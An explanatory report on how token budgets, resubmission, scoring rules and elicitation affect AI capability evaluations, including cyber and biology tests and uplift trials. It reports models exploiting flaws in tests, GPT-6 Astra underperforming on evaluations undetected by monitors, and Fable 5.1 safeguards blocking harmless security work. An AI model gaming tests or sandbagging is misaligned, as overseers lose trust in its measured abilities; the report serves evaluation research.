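All the models used the same simple scaffold. They could run commands and Python code on the first three benchmarks but had no tools for the last two. The token budget was 5 million per run for Humanity's Last Exam, 30 million for SWE-Bench Pro and 10 million for the others. Everything a model reads counts toward the budget, including text it rereads, so a model that rereads 100,000 tokens of notes and results at each of 100 steps uses about 10 million tokens. When the record of a run grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the older part with the model's own summary so that the model could keep working.

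After each submission, the software prompted the model either to refine its answer or to try a substantially different approach. Without feedback, the model received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. With feedback, it was also told whether the answer was right (or, on HealthBench, its score), and a fully correct answer ended the run. The experiment included five runs per task in each condition, almost 24,000 in total.

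The limit of 999 submissions hardly mattered, because the software also ended a run if another AI model judged that at least three submissions in a row were equivalent. In the setting without feedback, this "repetition guard" ended 92–100% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where it ended 66%.

### What larger budgets changed

McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's success at the token budget usual in published evaluations with its success at the much larger budget they tested. The usual budgets are rough estimates, because some publishers limit hours or steps instead of tokens. To put the benchmarks on one scale, the last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which is the total gain divided by log₁₀(tested/usual).

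| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Average gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

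The researchers conclude that the two software benchmarks show little room for improvement beyond their usual token budgets. For TerminalBench, that is mostly because the budget grew by less than 40%. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens, and the gain per tenfold increase in tokens was larger than on Humanity's Last Exam. On SWE-Bench Pro, the extra tokens improved scores very little.

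The FrontierMath result is fragile because it is based on only 12 problems. Each is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems. Some of the public problems may also have been in the newer models' training data.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain from a larger token budget came from repeated answers as well as longer thinking. The models had no tools, so they spent many of the extra tokens on further answers, whereas published evaluations of this benchmark typically accept only one. The gain was 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The effects of a larger budget and permission to resubmit are hard to separate here, because a model needs tokens to write each additional answer.

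### Cyber tasks and the 14-hour time horizon

The study also includes data that AISI had already collected on hacking. Ten models attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. In these tasks, a model has to exploit a weakness in a system to find a hidden piece of text. Five models attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens. The models always learned whether they had succeeded.

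AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, reported that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 percentage points per doubling. An evaluator who stopped at 2 million tokens could wrongly conclude that the model falls below a safety threshold.

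Token budgets also affect estimates of a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it can complete with a given reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, estimates that the best models had an 80% time horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed cap cuts them off first. No model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert about 20 hours.

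The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the finding of a large increase. In May, the longest task in the set took an expert 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* For most of those six, AISI had few timings of real experts. The 14-hour horizon therefore seems to be extrapolated beyond the tasks the models attempted.

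The apparent speed of progress also depends on the token budget. Among models from the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that time horizons doubled every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

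Still, AISI had a good reason to use the lower cap in May. Without it, the newest models succeeded so often that nobody could calculate their time horizons, and a constant cap made old and new models comparable. A low budget can also be enough to rank models, although a model's rank doesn't show whether it can break into a network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two openly available models with earlier closed models of similar ability, and the matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens.

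### What resubmission changed

McFadyen and colleagues measured the effect of resubmission by comparing the share of runs that succeeded on the first answer with the share that succeeded on any answer.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback, in points | Gain with feedback, in points | Submissions needed for 90% of the gain (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 12 / 13 |
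| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 4 / 3 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 3 / 3 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 14 / 5 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 | 3 / 3 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, about 24% of first answers were right. Resubmission raised success to about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. Feedback made a statistically significant difference only on this benchmark and SWE-Bench Pro.

A likely reason is that models had no other way to check their answers on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath they could at least test a calculation by running code, so they learned less from being told that an answer was wrong. A model that is confident in a wrong answer tends to repeat it until the guard ends the run, unless feedback gives it a reason to look for another.

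Feedback also lets a model find the answer by elimination. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model could have submitted each option in turn. But some of the remaining questions may have only a few plausible answers, and a correct thirteenth submission to one of those is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct first one.

On HealthBench, resubmission helped a good deal but a larger budget did almost nothing, probably because the answers are short. Ten separate runs with about 2,300 tokens each beat one run with 23,000, so a model can write several answers within the usual 16,000. The scoring also differs, because the budget analysis uses the average number of points and the resubmission analysis counts how many runs reached a pass mark of 0.38.

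### The best, first or last answer

Suppose a model submits a wrong answer, then the right one, then another wrong one. It succeeds if the evaluator counts its best answer, but fails if the evaluator counts its first or its last. The study's main results count the best answer.

That choice favours the model in the condition without feedback, because the evaluator, who has the answer key, identifies which of the model's answers is right. Oregon's portfolio candidates also submit their best work, but they have to choose it themselves.

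McFadyen and colleagues rescored the no-feedback runs by their first and last answers, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest fall was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. The researchers report no fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept a correct solution once they had found it. This can only be true of last answers, because first answers on SWE-Bench Pro scored 12.7 points lower than the best answers.

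Each way of counting suits a different user. The first answer matters to someone who asks only once, the last answer to someone who lets an agent work until it stops, and the best answer to someone who can test every attempt, such as a hacker who can see which exploit works.

People without a test can ask another AI model to pick the best answer, and a small pilot in the study suggests that this recovers much of the difference on some benchmarks. But a METR (2026) note on measuring ability cites work by Brown and colleagues in which, without an automatic check, common methods of choosing among answers stopped improving after several hundred samples.

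Counting the best answer also rewards grading errors. For HealthBench, McFadyen and colleagues compared the AI grader with two stronger ones and found that its errors had a standard deviation of 0.24 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. They argue that this doesn't bias the results, because the grader was too generous about as often as it was too harsh, but such errors cancel out in an average and not in a best score. An answer that deserves 0.30 would have about a 37% chance of being graded at or above the pass mark of 0.38, and if the errors were independent, at least one of three such answers would pass 75% of the time. The real effect is probably smaller because the errors tended to cluster in particular conversations. Still, some of the HealthBench gains may be lucky passes like those that retakes allow in licensing. Humanity's Last Exam doesn't have this problem, because its grader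 accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers.

### Who gets told whether an answer is right?

Feedback on correctness is realistic when it would also be available in actual use. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked, and a mathematician can have a computer check a formal proof. A programmer can run tests too, but often has to write the tests that would show whether new code works. A patient who asks a model for a diagnosis has no answer key, and neither does someone asking an open research question.

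For tasks like those on Humanity's Last Exam, the 25.2-point gain with feedback is therefore larger than most users would get from resubmission. Even the 9.3-point gain without feedback depends on users recognising the right answer. But an expert user may be able to reject some wrong answers, which would put their gain between the two figures.

Even in hacking, where the feedback is realistic, retrying without penalty may be unrealistic. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. An attack that succeeds on the twentieth attempt in such a network might have been stopped after the second in a well-defended one. Unlimited retries are a fair assumption when the target network is undefended or when attackers can work on a copy of the target's software on their own computer.

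Scores can also be too high because a model exploits a flaw in the test. In its cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it checked for this behaviour attempted it. Larger budgets and more submissions give a model more time to find such a flaw, so evaluators need to check how the model succeeded before they count a late success as real.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can use them all in one run or divide them among ten. A model can build on its earlier work during a long run, but starting a new run lets it avoid being stuck with an early mistake. McFadyen and colleagues compared the chance that one run succeeds with the whole budget to the chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds with a tenth of the budget each.

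| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total tokens at which ten runs start to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23–30 million |

Short runs do well on question-and-answer benchmarks because a model can finish an answer quickly. On the other three benchmarks, a model has to explore files or test ideas first, so ten runs beat one only when each gets a fairly large budget. The newest models gained least from splitting the budget across runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million.

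The comparison puts long runs at a slight disadvantage on Humanity's Last Exam, because the repetition guard ended most unsuccessful runs well before they had used 5 million tokens, often leaving much of the single run's budget unused. A new run may help mainly by getting the model away from an answer it keeps repeating, and a better prompt might do the same.

The average score on Humanity's Last Exam would have been a poor guide to pass@k. At least one of ten runs succeeded 61% of the time, but the figure would be over 99% if every question had a 42% chance of success per run. Shorter runs explain part of the difference, but some questions also seem to be fairly easy for the models and others almost impossible.

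### A curve instead of a score

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report success as a curve over the token budget. For N runs, the curve is

S(t) = (1/N) · Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here sᵢ is the best score in run i, κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score, and the last term is 1 if κᵢ is at most t and 0 otherwise. Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. The curve is then at 20% for a budget of 1 million tokens, 40% for 5 million and 60% for 10 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is only a lower bound.

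The curve can never fall, because a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one. It therefore can't show whether longer runs make a model's final answer worse. METR also points out that an evaluator who reads the result for 1 million tokens from the start of a 10-million-token run assumes the model would have worked the same way with a smaller budget. But someone with a day to finish a job plans differently from someone with a week. METR suggests telling models their budget and how the evaluator will score them. If a model is told that its best answer counts, it can score higher by submitting several different ones.

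The curves also show that newer models succeeded on more tasks and did so more reliably, while their savings in tokens were less consistent. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeed, to exclude lucky successes. This is sensible when comparing models but risky in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a model with a 10% chance of breaking into a system on each run would meet that standard in five runs only 8% of the time.

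Many published scores lack the information needed to place them on a curve. The researchers reviewed 89 test setups described in 61 sources, including model developers' reports and public leaderboards. Of these sources, 69% omitted the token budget, 46% omitted the number of submissions allowed, and 56% omitted the number of runs per task. A low score from such a source could come from a weak model or a small budget.

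Large budgets are less expensive than they sound, which weakens the main argument against them. In the March tests, a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,600 per model. The cost is rising, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. To reduce the cost, AISI has software that stops repeating a task once the estimate is precise or stable enough. In tests on public benchmarks, this saved 57–97% of the planned runs. The software requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, so that evaluators don't miss rare successes.

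Whether every model needs the same budget depends on the purpose of the evaluation. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends always scoring answers the same way, but varying how models produce them if the aim is to measure the most they can do. A regulator tracking progress needs matching budgets, while one checking whether a particular model is dangerous should keep raising the budget as long as the model's score keeps improving.

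### Which plateaus are real?

A curve may flatten because the model has reached its limit or because the test is holding it back. The second effect can be large. *AutoDataBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write training tasks for other models, gave the same agent 180 minutes instead of 45, and its score rose from 0.18 to 0.54. The agent had needed the extra time to try its tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty.

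McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in budget, which means the last doubling added less than 0.3 points. This standard is demanding on a large benchmark but weak on FrontierMath, where each model had 60 runs per condition. One more success there would add 1.7 points, so a plateau means that no run succeeded for the first time between 5 million and 10 million tokens. If 20 runs were still going at 5 million tokens and all of them failed, the true chance of a late success could still be as high as 14%.

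The strongest evidence of a model reaching its own limit comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, where it stopped making progress within 100 million tokens while other models got further in the same network. The newest model tested, Anthropic's Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but only after completing most of the steps, so its plateau reflects the length of the test more than the model's ability. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than the newer ones. This also looks like a limit of those models, because others kept improving with the same setup, but 12 problems are too few to be sure.

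On SWE-Bench Pro, these models have plausibly reached their limit with this scaffold. Neither a longer run nor ten separate runs helped much, and most unsuccessful runs ended with the model repeating itself. The researchers tried only one scaffold, and a better one might still raise the scores.

On Humanity's Last Exam, the protocol caused part of the plateau. Without feedback, five of the six curves flattened before 5 million tokens, but both feedback and starting again raised success on the same questions. The models also had no tools, so the results show little about what they could do with a search engine or a calculator.

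The HealthBench results are the hardest to interpret. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, perhaps because a model either knows the medicine or doesn't. But newer models levelled off at about the same score as older ones, which would be odd if medical knowledge were the only limit. The researchers suggest that the grader or the scaffold may be responsible. Human graders could check whether later answers in a sample are better in ways that the AI grader misses.

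AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra tokens still let a model solve new tasks. That check isn't enough for a safety evaluation. On Humanity's Last Exam, an evaluator who only increased the budget, without offering feedback or new runs, would have seen most of the curves flatten and stopped too early.

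## How developers set attempts and scaffolding in dangerous-capability tests

Evaluators can often raise a model's score by allowing more runs, a larger budget or a better scaffold, so they need a rule for when to stop. Developers and regulators have mostly settled on matching the effort of the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could make a hundred attempts and work on a scaffold for a month, a test with one attempt and a basic scaffold would understate the danger.

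### What the rules ask for

Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, evaluators were meant to approximate everything a plausible attacker could get out of the model, using the strongest available settings and scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses for safety reasons. Anthropic's policy of the same year required evaluators to assume that attackers might defeat a model's safeguards or steal its weights. They therefore tested without safeguards and considered what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolding, expert prompting and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). Google DeepMind used a slightly different reference point, the systems that other people were likely to build with the model.

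The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers who sign it to use state-of-the-art elicitation and guard against models that underperform on purpose. They must match the elicitation that realistic misusers could manage, and test the model with tools and scaffolds that match those it will have in normal use. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

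None of these documents sets a number of runs or tokens the way the USMLE sets four attempts. A fixed number would soon be out of date, but without one a developer has a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written commitments of 12 developers against 65 criteria. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was the highest at 34%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Such vague thresholds also weaken the matching principle, since a developer has to decide which attackers it is worried about before it can match their effort.

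Vague commitments are also hard to enforce. In California, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation.

### What one system card reports

A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model's tests when it releases the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, is a fairly detailed example. The two are the same model with different safeguards, and Mythos 5.2 replaced Mythos 5.1 in November. These are four of its tests:

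- ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each one into a working attack, and scores up to 16 marks for its progress.
- Firefox 147 gives it 50 categories of crash in an old version of Firefox and asks for an attack that can read a secret file. The test leaves out some of the browser's defences.
- ExploitGym contains 869 known flaws in a wider range of software.
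- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of multiple-choice questions about virology, many with images.

| Test | Runs per task | Scoring rule | Budget | Scaffold | Version without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 5 in each of two conditions | Average marks per run, share of marks over three random runs, and number of full attacks | 300 turns; tokens not reported | The benchmark authors' standard one | Final model, safeguards off |
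| Firefox 147 | 5 | Share of runs with a full attack | Not reported | Not reported | Final model, safeguards off |
| ExploitGym | Not reported | Number of attacks that used the given flaw | 2 or 6 hours; tokens not reported | Not reported | Final model, safeguards off |
| VCT | Not reported | Average over all runs | Not reported | Not reported | Used for several biology scores; not specified for this one |

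None of the four entries includes a token budget, and none of the tests uses a majority answer. The time and turn limits help somewhat, but a model that generates text twice as fast can do about twice as much in six hours.

ExploitBench was run under two conditions. If the model gives up early, the run ends in one condition, while in the other the software tells the model to keep trying until it succeeds or runs out of turns. Telling it to continue raised the average from 11.80 marks to 12.61. Mythos 5.1 built a full attack in 222 of the 410 runs, but the card doesn't break that number down by condition.

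The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the prompt. ExploitBench's public leaderboard, which Anthropic reproduces, shows the best level a model reached in three runs and its average over all runs. For Firefox 147, the card gives only the share of individual runs that succeeded, which was 98% for Mythos 5.1 and 52% for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5. With five runs in each of 50 categories, Opus 5's 131 successes could have come from as few as 27 categories or as many as 50, so the share of categories in which it succeeded at least once could be anything from 54% to 100%. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the results for each category.

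ExploitGym doesn't count a successful attack if the model used a different flaw from the one it was given. This rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can exploit a particular flaw, but a real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. Another copy of the model being tested judges which flaw was used, so judging errors may differ from one model to the next.

Refusals can make a dangerous model look incapable. Anthropic found this problem in its biology tests, so it took several of the scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version, which it had not trained to refuse harmful requests. That version still refused occasionally, and it may have been a little weaker than the final model. In the cyber tests, Anthropic switched off the safeguards but used the final model, which could still have refused because of its training. Refusals can't have had much effect on the Firefox 147 test, where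 the model succeeded 98% of the time, but the card doesn't show how many failures on the harder tests were refusals.

### A threshold of 50%

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that can complete 50% of a set of 100 hacking tasks. Its new model completes 20% of the tasks when given one attempt at each, and 55% at least once when given ten. Whether the model has crossed the threshold depends on how many attempts the developer counts.

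The tasks can't all be equally hard for the model, because a 20% chance on each would lead to at least one success in ten on 89% of them. The results would fit a model that has a 36% chance per run on 56 of the tasks and no chance on the other 44. For that model, the answer depends on the attacker:

| What the attacker can do | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Try once | 20% |
| Try ten times and recognise a success | 55% |
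| Try ten times, but with a 30% chance that each failure ends the attack | 37% |
| Collect ten answers without being able to check them, and use the most common one | 11–52% |

The 55% figure is right for attackers who can practise on their own copy of the target's software. If they have to practise on the real network, with a 30% chance of being caught after each failure, they would eventually succeed on 65% of the tasks the model can do, or 37% of all tasks.

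The last row covers attackers who can easily ask again but can't tell which answer is right. Using the most common answer works well if the model's mistakes are all different, because even two correct answers then outnumber any wrong one. If the model always makes the same mistake, that mistake is usually the most common answer, and using ten answers is worse than using one. Evaluators can't work out the majority score from the other two figures, so they have to measure it.

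Biology is often closer to this last case, because checking a plan may take slow and expensive laboratory work. The user's skill also matters. In Anthropic's tests, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. An expert may therefore get an answer close to the model's best, while a novice may get one closer to its average.

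Some attackers also don't care which target they hit. In another of Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 looked for new flaws in up-to-date open-source software from about 830 starting points. It reached the highest level, taking control of what the program does next, on 17 targets, or about 2%. An attacker who can try all 830 can pick from the successes, so the low rate is much less reassuring than it would be if the attacker had to hit one randomly chosen program.

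Anthropic's test of whether models can evade the screening of DNA orders seems to set its threshold too high. The test has two levels of concern, and even the lower one requires success with all ten pathogens tested, though an attacker would need only one. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen, so it officially fell short. Anthropic has other doubts about the test, including that designs can pass without being biologically functional, and plans to drop it. But the problem with the threshold would remain even if the grading were perfect.

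One test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures whether safeguards withstand a persistent attacker. The attacker gets n attempts to trick the model into giving harmful help, and the model passes only if it resists all of them. A model that gives harmful help in 1% of independent attempts has a 37% chance of passing when n is 100, but its average score of 99% would make it look much safer.

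A developer should choose the scoring rule when it sets the threshold. If it waits for the results, it can report the 20% and conclude that the model is well below the threshold. The rule should also suit the threshold's baseline. On the VCT, Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22%. Mythos 5.1 averaged 58%, so the comparison is between two averages. Comparing the model's best of ten answers with an expert's only answer would exaggerate the model's advantage, though the best of ten might still be the right measure of danger.

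### Leaving a margin

Even a test that matches today's attackers can be out of date a few months later. People build better scaffolds and learn to get more out of the same weights, and developers keep improving the model. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons made Anthropic's Mythos Preview look less impressive because they used a version that predated the April 2026 one. Some of the benchmarks were also too easy to show differences between the best models.

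In 2024, METR proposed a way to estimate what a model could do with moderately more effort, without the evaluator having to make all of that effort. Evaluators first improve the model and its scaffold on a set of practice tasks. Then they run the real test, read every failed run and sort the failures by cause:

- A *spurious* failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model might refuse, give up with most of its budget left, or lose part of its instructions to a software bug. Evaluators fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
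- A *real* failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators try to fix these on the practice tasks, but any that appear in the real test count as failures.
- A *tradeoff* has an easy fix for one task that might do harm on others. For example, a model may check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can either treat these as spurious or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept whatever failures remain.

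At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Another team can later test this claim by trying to improve the score. METR described the whole procedure as informed guesswork because it had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way.

The same categories help interpret current results. ExploitBench's prompt to keep trying fixes one spurious failure, giving up early. Another example comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without deliberately leaving a way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers tests on this network with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. Reporting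 that as a 92% success rate would be a mistake, because the fault is not evidence about the model.

The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If it also had 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%, since a model with that rate would fail 12 times in a row about 5% of the time. Developers have to add a margin for better scaffolds on top of this uncertainty.

The size of the margin depends on how much evaluators expect scaffolds to improve. If they expect the next year's scaffolds to prevent a quarter of a model's current failures, a model that now scores 33% would then score about 50%, so a developer with a 50% threshold should act at 33%. That fraction is hard to estimate, but developers could improve the estimate by retesting old models with new scaffolds and publishing how much the scores rose.

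Anthropic builds much of its safety margin into its safeguards. It isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known biological or chemical weapons, but it applies the safeguards meant for models that can. Its next threshold is for models that can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of that threshold but still restricted access to some of the model's biology abilities.

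That judgement rests partly on exercises with people, whose results are harder to compare with a threshold than a test score is. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the next model, Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of the threshold but objects that Anthropic hasn't explained what number would have crossed it. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much margin is left. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model. Some of these problems may be easy to fix, so the model may be more useful than the exercise suggests.

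A safety margin for scaffolding, whatever its size, does not protect against a model that hides its ability. In tests that pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI found that the model could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no cases of it underperforming on purpose. But extra runs are much less informative if a model may be failing deliberately, because the failures are no longer independent and twenty of them could all have the same cause.

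### Evaluators with a week and no access to the weights

Outside evaluators check a developer's judgement, but they usually have less time and less access to the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Other evaluators have had more than 20 working days, and some have had no access until the model was public.

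A week can be too short even for a test that runs automatically. Five runs on each of ExploitGym's 869 tasks, with the six-hour limit, could take up to 26,000 hours. An evaluator who can run 100 copies of the model at once could need almost 11 days for the runs alone, plus time to read the failures, fix the scaffold and start again. With less time, the evaluator has to use fewer tasks, fewer runs or a shorter time limit, each of which makes false reassurance more likely. Developers can help by letting evaluators send more requests at once.

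Charnock and colleagues divide access into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal |
| 2 | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words | Substantial |
| 3 | Full access to the model's internals, including the ability to fine-tune it | Comprehensive |

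Even at the first level, evaluators can learn a lot if the developer gives them a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The model's written reasoning also helps them tell a refusal or a low-effort attempt from a lack of ability. With word probabilities, they can get more precise results from the same number of runs. Only the third level lets them test what an attacker with stolen weights could do by training the model further.

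The EU code requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but doesn't specify what that means for a particular model. Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for large jumps in ability, and the third when a decision to release depends on the results. More access increases the risk of leaks and takes up more of the developer's staff time, but Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

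SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows what evaluators can do with a little more time. The biology testing lasted almost three weeks, from 26 October to 13 November. OpenAI provided several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards. Another early version, with only the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests to help evade DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The updated versions arrived on 6 November, which left a week to test them before the final report and 11 days before the public release. SecureBio would not have found the problem if it had received only the version with full safeguards, which always refused.

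### Does unlimited elicitation measure a system that nobody will build?

With enough fine-tuning, custom tools and hints, evaluators could get a model through many tests that it would otherwise fail. The result might reflect the evaluators' skill more than the model's ability. The developer would then be restricting a product because of a system that exists only in its own laboratory.

Anthropic admits that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1, the version for the general public, block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin. A security engineer who can't get help with a legitimate job is like a qualified candidate who fails a licensing exam.

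This is a good argument against elicitation with no limit at all, but it doesn't justify testing with a single run and a basic scaffold. Ten runs are usually cheap, and a prompt to keep trying costs almost nothing, so even an unskilled attacker is likely to use both. Once one skilled person publishes a good scaffold, thousands of others can use it without understanding how it works. OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber ability already covers what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a test without those tools wouldn't measure that ability.

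How much help a test should give the model depends on who the attacker is and how they would get the model. Fine-tuning belongs in the test if the developer plans to publish the weights or thinks someone could steal them. It is less relevant for a model available only through a monitored service. Expert hints would spoil a test of whether the model can help a novice, but they belong in a test of whether it can help a well-funded team with its own experts.

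Developers could make most of these disputes easier to settle by stating the assumed attacker's rough budget, skill and number of attempts, and by also reporting scores for weaker and stronger attackers. A developer that thinks 55% overstates the danger could then publish both that figure and the 20%, and explain why a real attacker would get only one try.

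## Internet access in model tests: comparison groups, leaked answers and side effects

Anyone misusing a model can also search the web, so a test that matches an attacker's effort usually has to give the model search and other tools. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* that Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 25% to 39% when it could use the web.

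When a model is tested with internet access, a person using the web without the model could achieve some of the same results. The model may also find the test's answers online, and it can act on real websites whose owners never agreed to take part.

### What a model adds to a search engine

A model that gives correct laboratory instructions adds little danger if anyone can find equally useful instructions with a search engine. To measure what the model adds, researchers run uplift trials. They randomly assign people to attempt a task with the internet alone or with the internet and a model, and compare the results:

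uplift = P(success with internet and model) − P(success with internet alone)

ABIM's open-book trial had a similar design, except that its comparison group worked from memory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in biology. In summer 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that modelled the steps of making a virus. One group of 76 had internet access, and the other 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and they could repeat each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

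The comparison works only if the first group has no access to a model. The researchers blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of the 76 later reported that they had occasionally used AI anyway, but leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

| Outcome | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 6.6% | 5.2% |
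| Completed the cell culture task | 55% | 69% |
| Completed the cell culture task, among people who stayed for the whole study | 63% | 80% |

More than half of the novices who worked without a model managed the task, compared with 69% of those who had one. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to 29. Without a comparison group, the 69% would look alarming, because it would seem to show that models can guide most novices through skilled laboratory work.

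Participants could keep trying, so models may have helped partly by making them faster. In cell culture, the group with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. A trial that recorded only who had succeeded by the end would have missed this difference.

### Reading a result of "no significant difference"

Four people with models and five people without them succeeded on the main outcome. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success, so the result does not show that the models made no difference.

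The trial was too small for a task this hard. Hong and colleagues estimate that if models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time and given false reassurance the other 64%.

The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. This evidence points towards a modest benefit. However, the researchers chose the combined analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance.

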